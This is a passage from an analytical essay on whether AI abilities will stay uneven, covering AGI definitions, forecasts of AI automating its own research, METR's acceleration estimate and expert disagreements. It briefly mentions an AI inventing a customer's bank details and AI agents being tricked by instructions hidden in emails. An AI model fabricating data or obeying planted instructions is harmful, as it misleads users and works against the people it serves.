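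"Forgetful AI" and "digital-only AI" are variants of the scenario in which progress continues. In the forgetful variant, poor memory also limits social interaction and problem solving, because both depend on remembering past events. In the digital-only variant, AI is weak at physical work and at interpreting complicated scenes, but its other abilities are unaffected. The digital-only variant most resembles the AI of late 2026, although today's systems also have poor long-term memory.

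Like the ten-ability checklist for AGI, the scale has little room to show abilities that keep rising past human level, as they do on a lagging plateau. Only a separate variant for superintelligence has scores above 5. Each score also covers a wide area. In the scenario where progress continues, AI outperforms experts at many kinds of structured reasoning but gets only 4 for problem solving, because it still does worse in complicated real-world situations.

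Hobbs and colleagues didn't assign probabilities to any of this. They used evidence up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts. The experts expected ability levels consistent with progress slowing or continuing, but considered a much wider range plausible.

The OECD paper describes how things might stand in 2030, while Mollick focuses on how AI would get from one uneven state to the next. A popular picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo shows one possibility, in which AI's abilities remain jagged but grow so quickly that they soon cover everything people can do. Mollick thinks AI might instead become far better than people at some tasks without ever quite covering the full range of human tasks, perhaps because memory is harder to fix than researchers expect.

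Mollick expects progress to come in sudden jumps. The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single problem, which he called a "reverse salient". Engineers concentrated on that problem, and solving it let the whole system advance. AI companies also tend to work on whatever is holding their products back.

Presentations are a small example. AI could summarise a book and plan the slides more than a year before it could make attractive ones, because it had to build each slide by writing code. When Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw readable text, its AI could make each slide as a single picture. Years of progress in reading and summarising suddenly became more useful, just as a job of ten tasks speeds up most when AI learns the last one.

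If Mollick is right, a job would hardly change for long periods of a plateau with lagging abilities, but would occasionally change suddenly. It would be hard to know in advance which weakness was the last one holding the job back. When Nano Banana Pro appeared, for example, users couldn't edit the slides, so correcting a figure was still a problem. Mollick observes that every sudden advance so far has left new tasks for people, but a few years of such advances can't show that this will always happen.

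### Why nobody could name the day AGI arrived

Even in the fastest of the OECD paper's four main scenarios, AI reaches human level on seven abilities but falls slightly short on the two physical ones. Hobbs and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a variant in which all nine abilities score 5, but somebody who thinks AGI should cover only mental work would say AGI had already arrived in the main scenario.

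On a lagging plateau, these disagreements could last for decades. Suppose AI can do half of all work, measured by its value, in 2027, 90 percent in 2035, 99 percent in 2050 and all of it in 2070. People who agreed on every fact about AI could still put the arrival of AGI 43 years apart, in 2027 if they define it as AI that can do most work and in 2070 if they define it as AI that can do all of it.

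People would also judge from different evidence. A mathematician might decide that AGI had arrived when AI solved a problem that had been open for a century. An economist might wait for a large rise in output, which bottlenecks could delay for years. A manager whose AI had just made up a customer's bank details would probably disagree with the mathematician, though both would be judging from real experience.

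Mollick proposed several lower tiers in *Superhuman?*, a One Useful Thing post written when GPT-4 was among the best models. "Weak AGI" beats an average human expert at every task in only some jobs. "Artificial focused intelligence" beats an average human expert, but not the best ones, at one important, clearly defined task. AI would reach these tiers on different dates for different jobs and tasks, instead of on a single date.

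The tiers are more informative than one yes-or-no question, but they don't fit AI in 2026 very well. AI has passed the "focused" tier at proving theorems, because it has solved problems that the best mathematicians could not. But it hasn't reached "weak AGI" in mathematics, because it can't do everything a mathematician does. Mollick seems to have expected AI to take over the other tasks in a job before it surpassed the best people at one of them. On a lagging plateau, the opposite can happen. If a law or contract took effect "when AGI arrives", a court would then have to decide the date.

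## Would such a plateau last?

The main reason to expect the gaps to close soon is that AI has begun to do the research that could close them. When an AI system can't remember last week's work or load a washing machine, it can take people years to find out why and build something better. If AI did the same research ten times faster, a weakness that would have lasted ten years might last one.

Faster research would shorten a plateau only if it helped the weakest abilities, because they determine how long the plateau lasts. Suppose robots that can do laundry are ten years away at the old pace, and AI research then doubles in speed. If everything improves twice as fast, they are five years away. But robots may have to practise on real shirts, and faster research wouldn't speed up that practice. Laundry would then still be almost ten years away, and AI would become more uneven in the meantime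 as other abilities improved faster.

### How much of its own research AI does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic had its own models rate how far AI had automated this work, and humans still supervised Claude on the tasks it led. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it will let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

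A share of tasks doesn't measure how much those tasks matter. One decision about which model to train next can matter more than a hundred pieces of code, and an AI model used to rate the work may fail to count a conversation in which two researchers agree to drop a project.

The figures are also hard to extrapolate. If Claude's share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100 percent in early 2028. If the odds instead keep multiplying at the same rate as between February and August (from about 1:99 to 26:74), the share passes 90 percent in February 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended Anthropic's data and got a result between these two. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. All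 three calculations assume that the remaining work is similar to the work Claude already does. If the last fifth needs an ability that Claude lacks, its share could level off at 80 percent.

We have some evidence about one such ability, choosing what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. That is fast improvement at something no program can easily check, though the experiment covered single steps and not a whole project.

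*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that today's gaps in AI ability partly reflect companies' priorities. Every serious AI company is trying to automate AI research, and for now has little reason to automate any other job except to raise or earn money. Companies have therefore probably found most of the easy ways to make AI better at research, but may have missed many for other kinds of work. Once AI does the research, companies could turn to the neglected abilities and improve them quickly.

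The exception for earning money is large, since AI companies already sell their models to many other professions. If a company made fixing a weakness, such as handling cloth, its main priority and saw no progress for several years, that would be good evidence that neglect hadn't caused the weakness.

### Is progress actually speeding up?

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, the research group that measures time horizons, investigated whether AI was making Anthropic's models improve faster. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025,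 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Together these figures imply that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Davidson's formula implies that research output should rise by a factor of between 1.35 and 2.5 if AI does 26 percent of research tasks. This rough comparison makes 1.7 at least plausible, although leading a task isn't the same as doing all of it.

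The estimate is not robust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

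Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, and that evidence about automated research depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

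Another dispute is about how much of the acceleration comes from AI and how much from chips. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain it. But researchers also use chips to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more of this computing power as its researchers became more productive. Tadepalli uses a simple model:

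software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of research labour and the company also doubles its research compute, the rate of progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised it by only about 46 percent (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), so Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

The distinction between AI's contribution and that of extra chips matters for how long a plateau would last, because a company can't keep doubling its research compute as easily as it can start more copies of Claude, and the copies need chips as well. AI could still deserve some credit for the extra chips if Anthropic wanted them because AI had given it more ideas to test.

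### The November 2026 forecast

METR's assessment was the biggest single reason the AI Futures Project sharply changed its forecast. In August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had barely changed the forecast. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with such AI would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the Q3.5 update, Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

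The AI Futures Project estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, much of the unevenness will end within about a year.

Lifland and colleagues were responding to a real surprise, since even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Speeding up progress 1.7-fold also takes more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under Tadepalli's formula, with no extra chips, labour would have to rise 2.6-fold. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that doubling the pace of progress would require staff to work about five times as fast.

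They estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to software research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
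| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that software research can speed itself up | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last date gets later if the model must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. The methods share much of their evidence, so the closeness of their dates is less convincing than it looks. If METR's figure is too high, or Anthropic's ratings are too generous, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

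AI might stay uneven even if the forecast dates are right. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and a superhuman AI researcher might still be unable to manage an office or repair a boiler. The forecast depends on that researcher finding general solutions to AI's remaining weaknesses. Some solutions exist, since people can learn to fold a shirt from one demonstration. But the AI researcher might need a lot of data from homes and offices to find them, and collecting it takes time however clever the researcher is.

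The forecast can be tested soon. If benchmark scores are rising faster than ever at the end of 2027 but AI companies still want their human researchers, it was wrong to infer from benchmark gains that AI could replace them. If AI does replace them but its memory and handling of objects still improve at the old pace, it was wrong to expect automated research to speed up progress in those areas.

### Remote workers and vanished weaknesses

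One argument is that a drop-in remote worker would let companies skip the awkward intermediate systems. This requires only an AI that can do everything a human remote worker does, not an intelligence explosion. But doing everything is difficult, and an AI with 95 percent of the necessary abilities still needs a colleague to cover the rest, so the company still has to rearrange its work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says it is naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and expect it to automate all white-collar work.

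The best evidence would come from companies that already use AI heavily. If each new model let them drop their special procedures and treat AI like any other employee, a sudden end to the plateau would look likely. If they kept building new procedures around each model's weaknesses, a sudden end would look less likely. Even an AI that could do all remote work perfectly would leave physical tasks, such as folding towels, undone.

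People who expect the gaps to close can also point to earlier gaps that closed within a few years, such as those in school competition mathematics and visual puzzles.

Developers tend to fix the easiest weaknesses first, so the remaining ones are probably harder than those already fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, even though GPT-5's total score was double GPT-4's. If the leading models of 2028 still scored zero for memory storage, past success in fixing other weaknesses would be a poor guide to progress on the hardest ones.

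### A chasm between two kinds of task

Toner's claim that AI can keep improving and keep failing in important ways doesn't require progress to slow down, because each cause of failure can persist while AI improves in other areas. An AI that gets better at mathematics doesn't automatically learn which administrator can approve an exception, and one that gets better at programming may still be tricked by instructions hidden in an email.

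Toner's argument is most open to doubt where it treats these obstacles as largely separate, because one advance could overcome several of them. An AI that learned on the job as well as people do could pick up the office's unwritten rules, remember which emails had fooled it, and get better at handling laundry. If a new general model improved sharply on all of these without special training for any of them, that would seriously weaken Toner's case.

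Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of self-improving AI measure only performance on verifiable tasks. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

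This is compatible with METR's result, because the evidence for it came mostly from tasks with clear answers. Progress could have doubled on those tasks but not on tasks without clear answers.

The rejected papers are direct evidence that open-ended research is still a weakness, but they don't show that the chasm is growing. For that, Kapoor and colleagues would need comparable measurements on both sides at several dates, and nobody has a good scale for open-ended work. Claude's improvement at choosing research steps suggests that AI is getting better at open-ended work too. Besides, an AI company needs its models to find changes that make the next model better, which it can often measure, rather than to write papers that reviewers like.

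Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If experts soon began accepting the papers, the chasm would be closing in the field where it matters most for self-improvement.

A separate reason they expect slow change is that people and organisations adapt slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it calls "normal" even though they transformed society. Kapoor and colleagues treat slow steps such as clinical trials as the starting point for analysis, because regulators might be able to speed up trials. Such delays wouldn't count as a plateau in AI's abilities, but they might look the same to a patient waiting for a drug.

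### Why Patel changed sides and Erdil didn't

Patel used to be one of the best-known advocates of the view that missing abilities would hold AI back. In a December 2025 essay, Patel noted that AI companies were paying to train models specially in skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, there would be little point in teaching them each skill in advance, and if they weren't, AGI wasn't close. Human workers are valuable largely because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job.

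Eleven months later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gave much earlier dates. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel changed the estimate after three months of arguing about the question and watching AI's progress in verifiable domains.

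Patel still says that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but has changed position on how they might gain those abilities. In 2025 Patel looked for signs that models were learning on the job. In 2026 Patel argues that models could first automate AI research, despite their present weaknesses, and then make so much progress in a single year that the weaknesses disappear.

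Whether the plateau lasts then depends on how much AI research resembles mathematics. In both, a program can check results, such as a finished proof or a trained model's score. But a computer can check most proofs with little computation, while a large training experiment may occupy thousands of chips for days. An idea that works in a small model can also fail in a large one. If AI companies had vast amounts of AI labour and still progressed only as fast as their supply of chips grew, the comparison with mathematics would not hold.

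Patel's change of mind is useful mainly as an example of how two people can agree about what AI can't do today but disagree by many years about how long that will last. It is only one person's view, and it doesn't independently confirm the early dates, because Patel took part in the same conversations as many of the people who now give them.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, still expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises his discussion with Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

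Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Together with the 2040 date, this implies a plateau of about thirteen years during which AI can do many of the things people now list as its weaknesses but still can't do all human work.

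Such a long delay is hard to explain. If AI can play an unfamiliar game and fold a shirt, it has presumably made large advances in planning and handling objects, and it could help with research on whatever remains. Erdil's date can be right only if AI research speeds up much less than Lifland and colleagues expect, or if some parts of human work stay hard to automate even with much faster research.

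The speed of research is a better test of the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo than Erdil's predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so he expects at least as much from AI as Erdil does. Erdil's median of 2040 would be hard to defend if AI-driven progress kept accelerating through 2027, including on open-ended work, but would look more reasonable if the acceleration METR measured faded as the easier research tasks ran out.

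### How long machines took to cross the human range

The history of AI gives some evidence about how quickly machines go from poor to excellent by human standards. AI Impacts collected cases in which researchers could compare machines with both beginners and experts:

| Task | Passage | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any person | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any person | More than 30 years |
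| StarCraft | Beginner to top professional | 21 years |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The games count against Bostrom's picture of AI passing from the level of the village idiot to that of the cleverest physicist in moments. Chess programs took half a century to cross the range of human ability.

But computers improved slowly for much of that time. If hardware doubled in power every two years, it became about 20 million times more powerful over 49 years. At the rate Davidson estimated for effective compute, about threefold a year, the same growth would take about 15 years. It should take somewhat longer than that, because effective compute includes software improvements, and chess software improved too.

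AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In 2021 the best models failed more than 90 percent of the school competition problems in the MATH benchmark, and in November 2026 Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude. Anyone who took chess as the typical case in 2021 would have expected AI to take decades to catch up with the best mathematicians. This progress weakens the historical argument more than any other observation, and it comes from general models, which resemble future systems more than a chess program does.

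Histories of single tasks can show that the human range isn't always narrow, but not how long a broad system will stay uneven, which depends on when AI starts to cross each range as well as how long each crossing takes. Suppose AI takes five years to cross the human range at each of ten abilities, but starts on a new one only every three years. It would finish crossing the range at the first ability 27 years before the last, so the plateau would be long even though each crossing was quick. If AI instead took 30 years over each ability but started them all at once, it would spend those years as something like a mediocre human colleague, then become an expert at everything at the same time.

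AI Impacts could also measure the full time machines take to cross the range of human ability only for tasks where they had already nearly matched or passed the best people. This leaves out the slowest tasks, so the typical crossing looks shorter than it is. Laundry is left out, for example, because robots still fold too slowly. If Erdil is right about 2027, robots will close that gap in about a year.
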